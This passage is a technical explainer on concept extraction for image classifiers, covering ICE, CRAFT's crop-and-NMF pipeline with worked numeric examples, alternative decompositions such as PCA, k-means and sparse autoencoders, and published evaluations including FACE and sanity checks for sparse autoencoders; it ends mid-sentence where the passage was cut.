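Here r is the number of concepts, Wⱼ is the vector of concept j, ūⱼ is its average coefficient over the 49 cells, and w and b are the class's weights and constant. The remainder comes from the part of A that UWᵀ doesn't reproduce. The importance of a concept, w·Wⱼ, is the same for every picture, but the amount of the concept varies between pictures. In earlier layers the relation isn't linear, so ICE has to average derivatives over many cells, and the importance is only an estimate.

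ICE is "invertible" in that one can feed UWᵀ into h in place of A and compare the predictions. Zhang and colleagues report that with 30 or more concepts, accuracy drops by 2–5%. In their human study, participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to find the same concept among five sets of examples. They succeeded 74% of the time for ResNet50 on ImageNet, 63% for Inception-V3 and 81% for a ResNet50 trained on birds, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues used only pictures that expressed the concept strongly and excluded participants who scored below 20%, so the task was easier than explaining an arbitrary picture.

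Fel and colleagues object that ICE ties concepts to a location, so that grass at the bottom of a picture counts as a different concept from grass at the top. The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues describe is not designed to do this. Its table has no column for position, so two cells with the same activations get the same coefficients wherever they are in the picture. The objection would apply if ICE gave each picture a single row with 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 columns, because each position would then have its own weights. The original TCAV does arrange activations this way, and Nicolson and colleagues confirmed that its vectors can depend on location. When all the examples had stripes on the left, TCAV produced a vector for stripes on the left.

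A weaker version of the objection could still apply to ICE. A cell's activations also depend on its surroundings. For example, grass at the top of a picture may border trees, while grass at the bottom borders the edge of the frame. If the network responds to the two differently enough, NMF may assign them to separate concepts. Fel and colleagues don't measure how often this happens. CRAFT averages the activations over each crop before factorising them, which should even out some of these differences.

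## How CRAFT extracts concepts from a network

CRAFT works on pieces of images, as ACE does, and factorises their activations, as ICE does. It cuts the pieces differently from ACE and adds a way to split up concepts that people can't interpret. The user needs a trained network, divided into g and h at some layer, and a set of images, but doesn't need labels or any further training of the network.

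### Choosing pictures and cutting crops

To explain a class, Fel and colleagues collect the pictures that the network assigns to it, whether or not the network is right. For "shovel", the set would include the astronaut photograph, if it were in the collection, and leave out any shovel that the network classified as a broom. They choose pictures by prediction because they want to explain the network, and labels only record what people thought was in the picture. If they kept only the correct predictions, they would lose the pictures in which a misleading feature, such as trousers, produced a wrong answer. They also argue that ignoring labels is a step towards reducing confirmation bias.

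The drawback is that the shovels the network missed are not in the set. Someone who wants to know why it missed them has to compute their concept coefficients afterwards and compare them with those of shovels it recognised. Users can also easily overlook the rule about predictions. In the instructions published with their code, Fel and colleagues ask for "a set of images from a class you want to explain", which many people would take to mean the pictures labelled with that class.

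CRAFT then cuts random crops from the pictures and enlarges each one to the network's input size. Fel and colleagues prefer plain crops to ACE's segments because a crop fills the whole input and needs no grey padding. Developers now often train networks on crops, so an enlarged crop resembles what the network has already processed. This argument is probably weaker for very small crops. Fel and colleagues' library cuts crops 64 pixels wide by default. In a picture 224 pixels wide, such a crop covers about 8% of the area, and enlarging it 3.5 times makes its textures much coarser.

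The crop size also limits what a concept can be. A small crop can show a dog's eye but rarely the whole dog. ACE cuts its segments at three scales, whereas a user of the CRAFT library chooses one crop size for each run. Crops also do not follow the outlines of objects, so many contain parts of several things. The factorisation can describe such a crop as a mixture of concepts.

### From crops to a concept bank

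The first part of the network, g, computes the activations of each crop. For a convolutional network, CRAFT averages each channel over the grid, so each crop gets a list of p numbers (2,048 at the end of ResNet50). The library's documentation strongly recommends cutting the network before its global average pooling, presumably because the grid is needed to locate a concept in the picture.

CRAFT stacks these lists into a table A with one row for each of the n crops and one column for each of the p channels. It then looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that solve

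min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖², with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The expression ‖A − UWᵀ‖² means squaring every entry of the difference between the two tables and adding up the results. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivatives. As in ICE, each column Wⱼ of W is a concept activation vector, so W, with p rows and r columns, is the concept bank. U has n rows and r columns, and its entry Uᵢⱼ is the coefficient of concept j in crop i. The activations of a single crop are then approximately a weighted sum of concept vectors:

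Aᵢ ≈ Uᵢ₁W₁ + Uᵢ₂W₂ + … + UᵢᵣWᵣ

Fel classifies this as a form of dictionary learning, in which an algorithm learns a set of building blocks (W) and how to combine them to represent each example (U).

The result is useful because the number of concepts, r, is much smaller than n or p. With 5,000 crops, 2,048 channels and 25 concepts, A contains about 10.2 million numbers, while U and W together contain 176,200. So few numbers can approximate A only if they capture combinations of channels that recur in many crops. But neither h nor the logit appears in the formula, so a combination can enter the bank without affecting the prediction. CRAFT therefore ranks the concepts afterwards.

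The formula doesn't determine r either. The best possible error can only stay the same or fall as r increases, so the user has to choose a value. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments, but their library defaults to 20, and the examples in its documentation use 10. A bank of 10 might contain a single concept for a dog's face where a bank of 25 has separate ones for the eyes and the nose. The number of concepts in a CRAFT explanation is therefore a poor measure of how many features the network distinguishes.

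CRAFT normally builds a separate concept bank for each class. If "shovel" and "tractor" both have a concept that people would call "dirt", the two concept vectors come from separate factorisations and may differ. Finding out whether the network uses the same feature for both classes requires comparing the vectors.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only three channels and the bank contains two concepts, W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3). These are the coefficients of three crops:

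| Crop | Activations | Coefficient of concept 1 | Coefficient of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Crop 2 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| Crop 3 | (4, 3, 3) | 2 | 1 |

Crop 3 contains twice the first concept and once the second, since 2 × (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (4, 3, 3). UWᵀ reproduces A exactly in this example, but with real activations it almost always only approximates A.

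The second channel belongs to both concepts. Its activation is 1 in crop 1 and in crop 2, although these crops have no concept in common. Someone who collected the crops that activate this channel would get a mixture of both concepts and might not be able to name it. The channel identifies the two concepts only in combination with the other two channels, which is why CRAFT looks for directions instead of interpreting the channels one at a time.

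The scale of a coefficient is arbitrary. If W₁ were (4, 2, 0) and its coefficients were half as large, the product would be the same. One can say that crop 3 expresses concept 1 more strongly than crop 1 does, because both coefficients multiply the same vector. But the coefficients 2 and 1 in the last row don't show that concept 1 is stronger than concept 2 in that crop.

### Why the numbers can't be negative

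Without the constraint, many other pairs of vectors would reproduce the three crops equally well. One such pair is the sum and the difference of the two concepts, (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3). Crop 1 is half of the sum plus half of the difference, and crop 2 is half of the sum minus half of the difference. But it would be hard to show anyone what a negative amount of the difference looks like. When U and W can't be negative, each concept in a crop can only add to the activations, so it is reasonable to think of a crop as being composed of its concepts.

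Non-negativity also makes zeros informative. Crop 1 has a zero in the third channel, where concept 2 is positive. No other concept can cancel that positive value, so if the reconstruction is exact, crop 1's coefficient for concept 2 must be zero. The ReLU produces many zeros, and each one limits which concepts a crop can contain and which channels a concept can use. Fel and colleagues therefore expect non-negativity to encourage sparse tables, in which most entries are zero. Each concept then involves relatively few channels, and each crop relatively few concepts. The formula doesn't enforce sparsity, because allowing a small error at a zero often gives a lower total error than reproducing the zero exactly.

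In exchange, a concept can't include the absence of a feature. TCAV can produce a direction like (2, 0, −3), which could represent "the first channel without the third", but NMF can't. A concept can still count against a class, because h may lower the logit when the concept is present, but such concepts are likely to be under-represented in the bank. CRAFT builds the bank from pictures that the network assigned to the class, and a feature that strongly lowers the class's logit will be rare in them. This could matter for pairs such as the kit fox and the red fox, where the network may assign a picture to one class because it lacks a feature of the other.

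The method also requires non-negative activations. ResNet50's ReLU produces them, and averaging over the grid keeps them non-negative. Fel and colleagues note that any other non-negative activation function would also work, and their library's documentation warns users to check that activations are non-negative. If a layer outputs (2, −1, 3), the closest UWᵀ can get is (2, 0, 3), so the information in the negative number is lost.

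This restriction affects many transformer layers. Setting negative activations to zero would give h a different input from the one the network normally passes on. Adding a constant to each channel to make every number positive keeps all the information, but zero then no longer means that a channel is inactive, so the argument about zeros fails. Splitting each channel into a positive and a negative part doubles the width of the table and treats "strongly negative" as a separate feature. Otherwise, the user has to find a suitable layer in the network or choose a decomposition that allows negative numbers.

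### Coefficients for a new picture

Once CRAFT has the bank, it can describe a picture that was not part of the factorisation. It keeps W fixed and looks for the coefficients u that best reproduce the new activations:

min ½‖g(x) − uWᵀ‖², with u ≥ 0

This is a non-negative least squares problem, which is much easier than the original factorisation because it is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best one overall. The picture x can be a crop or a whole photograph. In the worked example, a new picture with activations (2, 2, 3) gets the coefficients (1, 1), since (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3).

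A picture gets coefficients even if the bank doesn't fit it. For another picture with activations (5, 0, 0), the best coefficients are (2, 0), which give (4, 2, 0). Concept 1 then appears as strong in this picture as in crop 3, although the picture's second channel is zero. The mismatch shows only in the remainder, (1, −2, 0), whose squared size is 5, compared with 25 for the activations.

The "ski pants" in the astronaut photograph may be a case of this kind. If the pictures behind the "shovel" bank contained no spacesuits, CRAFT can represent the suit only as a mixture of the concepts in the bank, and "ski pants" may be the closest match. The explanation could still be right, because the network may process the suit much as it processes ski pants, but a large coefficient is not enough to establish this. It would also help to know how much of the suit's activations the bank leaves unexplained.

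### Showing a concept to people

To show what a concept responds to, CRAFT sorts the crops by their coefficients for it and displays those with the highest. The library shows ten per concept by default. Fel and colleagues applied the method to ResNet50V2, a variant of ResNet50, and gave these names to some of the concepts they found:

| Class | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Chain saw | engine, saw blade, human head, vegetation, jeans, tree trunk |
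| Church | vault, cross, stained glass |
| Garbage truck | dumpster, truck door, two-wheeler |
| English springer | eyes, nose, fluffy ears |

Only two of the six concepts for "chain saw" are parts of the saw. The others relate to the person holding it and the place where people use it, much like the jerseys that ACE found for "basketball". "Two-wheeler" is a strange concept to find for "garbage truck". Motorbikes might often be parked near such trucks, or the concept might really be about wheels. It's impossible to tell which from the name alone, though more crops might help.

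The ten crops with the highest coefficients are only 0.2% of 5,000, so a name that fits them may not fit the rest. For example, a concept whose top crops all show jeans may also have moderate coefficients on many crops of blue tarpaulin. It is therefore safer to look at crops with mid-range coefficients too before relying on a name.

Fel and colleagues also ran CRAFT on a ResNet50 with random weights, following a sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues had proposed for heat maps. The three most relevant concepts for "chain saw" were based mainly on colour and looked nothing like those from the trained network. CRAFT therefore passes the check, since its concepts depend on what the network has learned. However, the factorisation still found groups of similar crops in the untrained network, so similarity among a concept's crops is weak evidence on its own that training produced the concept.

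### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Users of ACE and ICE have to choose a layer in advance, and the choice affects which concepts they find. Late layers tend to merge features because the end of a classifier only has to separate the classes. Training therefore pulls the activations of pictures from the same class closer together, a tendency known as neural collapse. The difference between a parachute's canopy and its cords matters less in later layers if both lead to the answer "parachute". Features with separate directions in an earlier layer can therefore share one in a later layer, and the crops for that direction look like an incoherent mixture.

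Fel and colleagues deal with this by applying the method again to the unclear concept, which is the "recursive" part of CRAFT's name:

1. Take the concept's coefficients over all the crops and find the 90th percentile. Keep the crops above it, which are the 10% that express the concept most strongly.
2. Cut the network at an earlier layer and compute the activations of these crops there.
3. Factorise the new activations. The columns of the new W are the sub-concepts.

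The CRAFT paper illustrates the procedure with the class "parachute". The class itself can be regarded as the first concept, since the pictures assigned to it already form a group at the logits. Factorising crops of these pictures at a layer before the logits splits the group into concepts, and ACE and ICE can be seen as methods that stop after this step. If one of these concepts, C₁, is still unclear, CRAFT takes the crops that express it most strongly and factorises them at an even earlier layer, which gives the sub-concepts C₁₁, C₁₂ and so on. For example, if the crops for C₁ showed a mixture of fabric, cords and sky, the earlier layer might still have a separate direction for each, which the second factorisation could find. Repeating the step produces a hierarchy of concepts for the class.

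People generally found sub-concepts more coherent than the concepts they came from, but it is harder to tell how a sub-concept relates to the prediction. If the late layer has merged canopy and cords, the layers after it can't treat them differently, and replacing one with the other might not change the logit. The sub-concepts then show which features fed into the merged concept, but the merged concept more accurately describes what the late layer passes on.

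Another limitation is that the second factorisation breaks down all of the earlier layer's activations on the selected crops, not just those that contribute to the concept being explained. If canopies usually appear against the sky, "sky" may turn up as a sub-concept even if it contributed nothing to C₁. A user could test this by removing the sub-concept from the earlier activations and checking whether the coefficient of C₁ falls.

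The 10% threshold is also a convention. If a concept is present in 40% of the crops, CRAFT leaves out three quarters of them, and the sub-concepts describe only its strongest forms. Each step also keeps only a tenth of the crops, so 5,000 crops become 500 after one step and 50 after two, which would be two crops per concept for a bank of 25. A user who wants to go back several layers has to start with far more crops or look for fewer sub-concepts.

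A person also decides which concepts are unclear, and this brings back some of the subjectivity that automatic extraction was supposed to avoid. A network may use a group of features as a unit in a way that no person would think of, and a user who keeps splitting the group until every part looks familiar may miss the feature that the network uses.

### Limits of the factorisation

Fel and colleagues note that NMF is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. In practice, software approximates a solution by fixing W and solving for U, then fixing U and solving for W, and repeating until the error stops falling. Each step is a convex non-negative least squares problem, like the one for a new picture. The combined problem isn't convex, so the procedure may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and a different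 starting point may lead to different concepts.

A perfect solution may not be unique. If the sample in the worked example contained only two crops, (4, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 3), each a mixture of both concepts, W₁ and W₂ would reproduce them exactly, with coefficients (2, 1) and (1, 1). But so would a bank made up of the two crops themselves, with coefficients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both banks have zero error, so the formula does not favor the separate concepts over the mixtures. Adding the crop (2, 1, 0) to the sample rules out the second bank, which could produce this crop only by subtracting (2, 2, 3) from (4, 3, 3), and negative coefficients are not allowed.

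Crops that show a concept by itself help NMF separate the concepts, which is a good reason to use small crops and many pictures. If chain saw blades and engines appeared together in every crop, CRAFT might return "blade and engine" as one concept, even if the network had a separate direction for each.

Fel and colleagues repeated one experiment with five random seeds, using 100,000 pictures each time, and measured how the logit changed as they removed or added concepts in order of importance. They find it reassuring that the curves varied little between runs, but two runs could find different concepts and still produce similar curves. Matching the concept vectors from different runs and computing their cosine similarities would test more directly whether the runs found the same concepts. Fel and colleagues note that there is no formal guarantee of uniqueness, and suggest that sparsity constraints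 and other forms of regularisation might help.

CRAFT also needs enough pictures of the class. The instructions with the code recommend at least 500, although one example in the library's documentation uses only 50 per class. ImageNet easily provides 500, but there may be far fewer pictures of a rare disease or an unusual machine fault. A concept that appears in one picture out of fifty may not reduce the error enough to be included in the bank. Misclassified pictures are often rare too. If only three of 1,000 pictures classified as "shovel" show astronauts, they hardly change the factorisation, and their distinctive features probably won't become a concept.

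Some concepts remain hard to name even with enough data and a good solution. Fel and colleagues suggest that image-captioning software could describe the crops in words. The captions would not depend on what the researcher hoped to find, but they would describe what the crops visibly have in common, which may not be what the network responds to. Fel and colleagues also note that nobody has a mathematical measure of how understandable a concept is, so comparing methods on this point requires experiments with people, which take time and money.

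## How the choice of decomposition changes the concepts

Someone who replaced NMF with another algorithm would get different concepts from the same network and the same crops. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods nevertheless solve the same problem. Each looks for tables U and W whose product UWᵀ is as close as possible to the activations A. They differ in what they allow U and W to contain:

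| Method | Constraint | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere | ACE |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The columns of W are at right angles to each other and have length 1 | A variant of ICE |
| NMF | U and W have no negative entries | ICE, CRAFT |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U from A, with at most K non-zero entries per row | Mostly work on large models |

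The formula covers only the factorisation. ACE's grey padding and CRAFT's crops also influence the concepts, so comparing the published methods would mix up several causes. With a common formula, one can change only the constraint and keep the network and data fixed.

### What each constraint does

The three crops from the worked example for CRAFT are enough to show the differences. Their activations were (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (4, 3, 3), and the third crop contained twice the first concept and once the second. These are solutions for each method:

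| Method | Concept vectors | Description of crop 3 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, two clusters | (1, 1, 1.5) and (4, 3, 3) | The second vector | 6.5 |
| PCA, two directions | (10, 8, 9) and (10, 1, −12), scaled to length 1 | 13 parts of the first to 1 part of the second | 0 |
| NMF, two concepts | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) | Twice the first plus the second | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoder, three units, one active | (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 3) and (4, 3, 3), scaled to length 1 | A multiple of the third vector | 0 |

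k-means puts crops 1 and 2 in the same cluster, although they have no concept in common. Both have fairly small activations, so they lie closer to each other than to crop 3. Since k-means can't describe crop 3 as a mixture, it has to treat it as something new. Its advantage is that it replaces each activation with the average of a group of real ones, which usually keeps the result close to what the network produces.

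PCA reproduces the crops exactly, but its directions are hard to interpret. The first is close to an overall average of the crops. The second contrasts the first channel with the third, and crop 2 is some of the first direction minus an equal amount of the second. PCA can't return the two original concepts because its directions must be at right angles, and the concepts aren't, since they share a channel. It can also reconstruct negative activations, which a ReLU never outputs. Fel and colleagues add that PCA may miss a feature present in every picture, such as the head in pictures of dogs, because it finds directions in which the activations vary. This applies when PCA subtracts the average first, as it normally does.

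NMF recovers the original concepts in this example, because it allows mixtures but not negative amounts.

The sparse autoencoder has a third unit, which stands for the combination of the two concepts, so it can describe each crop with a single unit and still make no error. This third unit is a useful discovery if the network handles the combination in a special way. Otherwise, the autoencoder has merged two concepts just because they occurred together. The error is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

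### What an error of 0.57 leaves out

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF on the penultimate layers of three networks, using 10 ImageNet classes and 16,000 images for each class. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these were presumably crops. For ResNet50, they found:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of zeros in U | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
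| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

The "sparsity" column must give the share of coefficients that are zero, although the paper's text says it gives the share that are not. k-means uses one concept per image, so its 0.95 implies 20 concepts in total. For NMF, 0.44 then means that an image contains on average about 11 of the 20 concepts. That is a long list for someone trying to tell what is in a crop, even if many of the amounts are tiny.

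The order of the errors follows from the constraints. When activations are non-negative, every k-means solution also satisfies NMF's constraints, so the best NMF solution is at least as good. A theorem from 1936 shows that no method with the same number of concept vectors can have a lower error than PCA. The experiment measures how large the gaps are. PCA's error of 0.54 is the lowest possible with 20 vectors, and ruling out negative numbers adds only 0.03, so most of NMF's error comes from using so few vectors.

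It isn't clear whether 0.57 is the length of the remainder divided by the length of the activations, or the ratio of their squared lengths. In the first case, the squared ratio is about 0.32, so the concepts account for roughly two thirds of the activations' squared length. In the second, they account for only 43%. Either way, NMF leaves out a large part of the activations, and rare features such as the astronaut's suit are likely to be in that part.

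To measure instability, Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of the data, paired them to match the vectors as closely as possible, and measured each pair's cosine similarity. Lower scores mean more similar concepts, so 0.14 presumably corresponds to an average similarity of 0.86. PCA is unstable because a slight change in the data can rotate two directions with nearly the same variance into each other.

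Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. This is reasonable for ResNet50, where NMF is second in all three columns. It also tied with k-means at keeping individual reconstructions close to real activations, though PCA was better at preserving their overall distribution. But none of these measures shows whether people understand the concepts. The argument that people understand NMF's concepts relies on the earlier human studies of ICE and CRAFT, and on example crops that Fel and colleagues consider "particularly interpretable".

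### Whether the prediction survives the replacement

A large remainder doesn't necessarily affect the classifier's output. In the penultimate layer, leaving it out changes a class's logit by its dot product with the class weights w, which is zero if the remainder is orthogonal to w. Even a small remainder can change the prediction if it points along w.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) checked how much the remainder matters by feeding UWᵀ into h in place of A, as Zhang and colleagues had done for ICE. They used pictures that ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet50, classified correctly. With CRAFT's reconstruction, the network still answered "train" for only 40% of the train pictures. An explanation of "train" in terms of those concepts would therefore describe activations that mostly lead to a different answer. For the dog breed English springer, the answer stayed the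 same but the probabilities shifted considerably.

They measure such shifts with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the list of class probabilities computed from the real activations and q the list computed from the reconstruction, then

KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

This is zero when the two lists are identical. With two classes, a change from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40% gives a divergence of about 0.23, although the most probable class is still the same. *FACE* adds this quantity to the NMF problem:

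min ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ·KL(p‖q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0

The weight λ determines how much the second term counts. The loss now penalizes a bank that reproduces the activations well but changes the predictions. The usual NMF procedure can't handle this term, so the software uses gradient descent, with gradients computed through h, and sets negative entries of U and W to zero after each step.

With this method, the network gave the original answer for every picture in every class tested. On a ResNet-34, the average divergence fell from CRAFT's 0.240 to 0.220 for ImageNet and from 0.600 to 0.458 for COCO, which contains everyday scenes, including the trains. For CelebA, celebrity portraits that the researchers sorted into four classes, it fell from 0.110 to 0.021.

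The added term probably doesn't explain all of this improvement. In an appendix, Bhusal and colleagues vary λ on ImageNet. The divergence is 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵, where the term has almost no influence, up to 10⁻⁵, the value they recommend for ImageNet. Above that it rises, although a heavier penalty should reduce it, so the optimisation probably fails there. *FACE* also has a lower squared reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six combinations of dataset and network. CRAFT minimises only that error, so if both methods used the same crops, CRAFT's software must have stopped at a poor solution. The different starting point and optimiser may therefore account for much of the gain. On CelebA, Bhusal and colleagues use a λ of 10⁵, so the term is more likely to be responsible for the improvement there.

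We also can't identify the right concepts by checking whether they preserve the network's predictions. In the worked example, PCA and NMF both reproduce the activations exactly, so both preserve every prediction, yet their concepts are entirely different. For pictures of grey-haired people, CRAFT's top concept was hair, while *FACE*'s was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the face. But they only show that a bank containing this concept preserves the predictions better, and a bank with the vectors arranged differently might do just as well. They also haven't tested whether people understand the new concepts.

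CRAFT's own check on a network with random weights doesn't test any of this, so a concept bank can pass it and still lose most of the trains.

### Why large models led to sparse autoencoders

NMF is practical for the crops of one class, but much less so for DINOv2's activations on all of ImageNet. DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained without labels and used as a general-purpose source of image features. Each picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches with 768 activations each, so for 1.28 million pictures the activation matrix A would have about 250 million rows and 190 billion entries. Many entries would be negative, which rules out ordinary NMF.

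A sparse autoencoder avoids both problems. It computes the coefficients with a simple formula, usually a single layer:

U = σ(AE + b)

Here E is a table of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is a function that sets most of the results to zero. A second table, W, turns the coefficients back into activations, as in NMF. E and W can contain negative numbers, so A can too. Training adjusts E, b and W on small batches of activations, with the same software and hardware used to train the networks themselves. The coefficients for a new picture then take only one pass through the formula, whereas CRAFT has to solve a least squares problem.

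To make U sparse, the original design penalizes the size of the coefficients, TopK keeps only the K largest for each item, and JumpReLU sets any coefficient below a threshold learned in training to zero.

These autoencoders usually have more units than the layer has channels, because researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have channels by giving the features overlapping directions (the superposition hypothesis). Training an autoencoder on all classes together also produces one bank of concepts for the whole network, so a user can check directly whether two classes share a concept.

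Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, compared such autoencoders with two versions of NMF that accept negative activations. Semi-NMF drops the constraint on W, and Convex-NMF builds each concept vector as a weighted average of real activations. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts, of which about 90% are zero for any given patch:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability across runs |
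|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 89.9% | 0.539 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

The stability score here is the average cosine similarity between matched concept vectors from runs that differ only in their random starting point. A higher score is better, unlike in the table for ResNet50.

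The autoencoders reproduce the activations much better than either version of NMF, but a TopK autoencoder finds substantially different concepts each time it is trained. Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 means roughly half the concepts return in another run and half are new, though the average would be the same if every concept had shifted moderately. In one example, the closest match in another run to the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a similarity of 0.58. A user who bases an explanation on such a concept can't tell whether it reflects the network or the autoencoder's random start.

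### Tying the concepts to real activations

In an ordinary sparse autoencoder, a concept vector can point in any direction, including directions that no picture produces. Many different sets of vectors reproduce the data about equally well, and the starting point affects which set training finds. An archetypal autoencoder limits the choice by requiring each concept vector to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These vectors form the convex hull of the data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points.

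In the worked example, the constraint would allow (2, 2, 3) because it lies halfway between crops 2 and 3. It would rule out PCA's (10, 1, −12) because an average of non-negative numbers can't be negative. Concepts can still be mixed under this constraint, since (2, 2, 3) contains both original concepts.

Learning a separate weight for each of 250 million patches would be far too expensive. Fel and colleagues therefore first use k-means to reduce the patches to 32,000 centres and form the averages from these. The centres are averages themselves and don't include the most extreme activations, so the relaxed version of the method allows each concept vector to deviate slightly from the hull:

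Wⱼ = (weighted average of the centres) + (small correction)

Convex-NMF uses nearly the same constraint and is just as stable, but combining the constraint with an autoencoder raises the explained variance from 55% to 89%.

Part of the relaxed version's stability may come from its vectors being more alike than those of the TopK autoencoder. Their stable rank, a measure of how many directions a set of vectors effectively covers, is 5.9, compared with 141.6 for the TopK autoencoder. Fel and colleagues treat a low rank as a sign of useful structure, but it can also raise the stability score, because vectors that resemble each other within a bank will also tend to resemble those from another run.

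Fel and colleagues ran a more convincing test, with known answers. They made 12 sets of collages, each picture showing four objects such as different gems, and checked whether every kind of object had a concept that was active when the object was present. With DINOv2, the archetypal autoencoder was right 95% of the time and the TopK version 81%. The TopK result is worse than it looks, because always answering "absent" would be right about 71% of the time if the 12 sets contain 9 to 20 kinds of object, one set for each number. Collages of separate objects are also much simpler than photographs, where an object and its usual background are hard to separate.

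On natural photographs, the relaxed version found some concepts that few people would have thought to look for, including one that responded to the shadows of dogs and another that responded to barbers but not their customers.

### Tests against random baselines

CRAFT's random-weights check keeps the decomposition and randomises the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a trained network and fixes parts of the autoencoder at random values, to test how well the autoencoder scores without learning the concepts properly. Most of the experiments used language models, but the autoencoders and the arguments for them are largely the same in vision.

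The first experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as they would be in real data. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. So an autoencoder can reproduce activations fairly well and still miss most of the features that generated them.

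On real activations, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted kinds. The first kept its concept vectors at their random starting values, the second let them turn by at most about 37 degrees, and the third fixed at random which inputs activate each unit. The second came closest to the ordinary autoencoder. In one typical comparison, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. In another test, one language model described what activates a unit, and a second model used the description to predict the unit's activity on new texts. The predictions were 88% accurate for the restricted autoencoder and 90% accurate for the ordinary one.

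Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. They found the trained version significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 tests of whether a single unit can identify a topic, and in 20 of 30 tests of editing the model's output. Training clearly helps, but the gaps are often small, so a good score is poor evidence that the concepts are the network's own. With 73,728 units, some will fit almost any topic by chance.

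The only test on images was an informal look at pictures that activated rarely used units in autoencoders for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Some units in the trained autoencoders responded to clearer themes than units in random autoencoders did, but in two of the four layers many were ambiguous.

### Tests against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, look for a measure that can tell trained and untrained autoencoders apart. They use photographs in which people have marked attributes, such as a bird's striped belly, and record whether each unit is active in each photograph. A unit matches an attribute well if it is active in most photographs that have the attribute and in few that don't.

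One unit is often not enough, because autoencoders tend to split a concept between several units. The procedure therefore picks the best unit, sets aside the pictures it covers, picks the unit that best covers the rest, and stops when another unit no longer helps. It counts the attribute as detected if any of the chosen units is active. This works if one unit responds to striped bellies on small birds and another to those on large birds. It doesn't suit Klotz and colleagues' own example, in which one unit responds to stripes and another to bellies, because a striped belly requires both to be active.

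A larger autoencoder has more units and so gets better matches by chance, which Klotz and colleagues correct for by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder. Even then, a unit may match "striped belly" only because birds with striped bellies usually sit in reeds. To rule this out, they generated pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, for example the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. When the belly changes from plain to striped, the units matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off.

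They report that, of all the measures they tried, only their two reliably separated trained from untrained autoencoders of CLIP and DINOv2 activations. Larger autoencoders matched the annotations better but tended to respond less correctly to the changed pictures, so they recommend a moderate size. This counts against simply adding units to find more of a network's features.

Like TCAV, this test is limited to attributes that people listed beforehand. A unit that responds to the shadows of dogs would add nothing to the score unless an annotator had labeled shadows.

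## Ranking concepts by their effect on the prediction

A concept can describe a class's pictures well and still have no effect on the class's score. Fel and colleagues give the example of grass in photographs of St Bernards. The network's activations may record the grass, so a concept bank without it would reproduce those activations badly, but the network might recognise the dog just as well on a carpet. As a numerical example, take a penultimate layer with three channels and class weights of (1, 0, −1). A concept with the vector (0, 5, 0) adds nothing to the logit, however much of it a picture contains, because its only nonzero channel has a weight of zero. NMF doesn't use the class weights, so it can't distinguish this concept from one that determines the prediction.

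People can't reliably judge how much a concept affects the prediction by looking at the crops. Most would guess that "dog's head" matters more than "grass", but a network can rely on the background, as one did when it used snow to tell huskies from wolves. Concept methods therefore calculate an importance for each concept. ACE and ICE use derivatives, as TCAV does, whereas CRAFT varies the concepts and measures how much the output changes.

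### How CRAFT calculates importance

CRAFT draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each concept. Together these numbers form a mask, M. It multiplies each of the picture's concept coefficients by the number for that concept, so a concept with 0.9 stays almost at full strength and one with 0.1 nearly disappears. It then rebuilds the activations from the weakened coefficients and runs the rest of the network on them:

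Y = h((u ⊙ M)Wᵀ)

Here u is the picture's list of coefficients, ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and Y is the output, for instance the logit of the class. RISE does something similar with patches of the picture. After many masks, CRAFT calculates how much of the variance of Y involves each concept. For this, Fel and colleagues use the total Sobol index, which comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how the inputs of a calculation affect its result:

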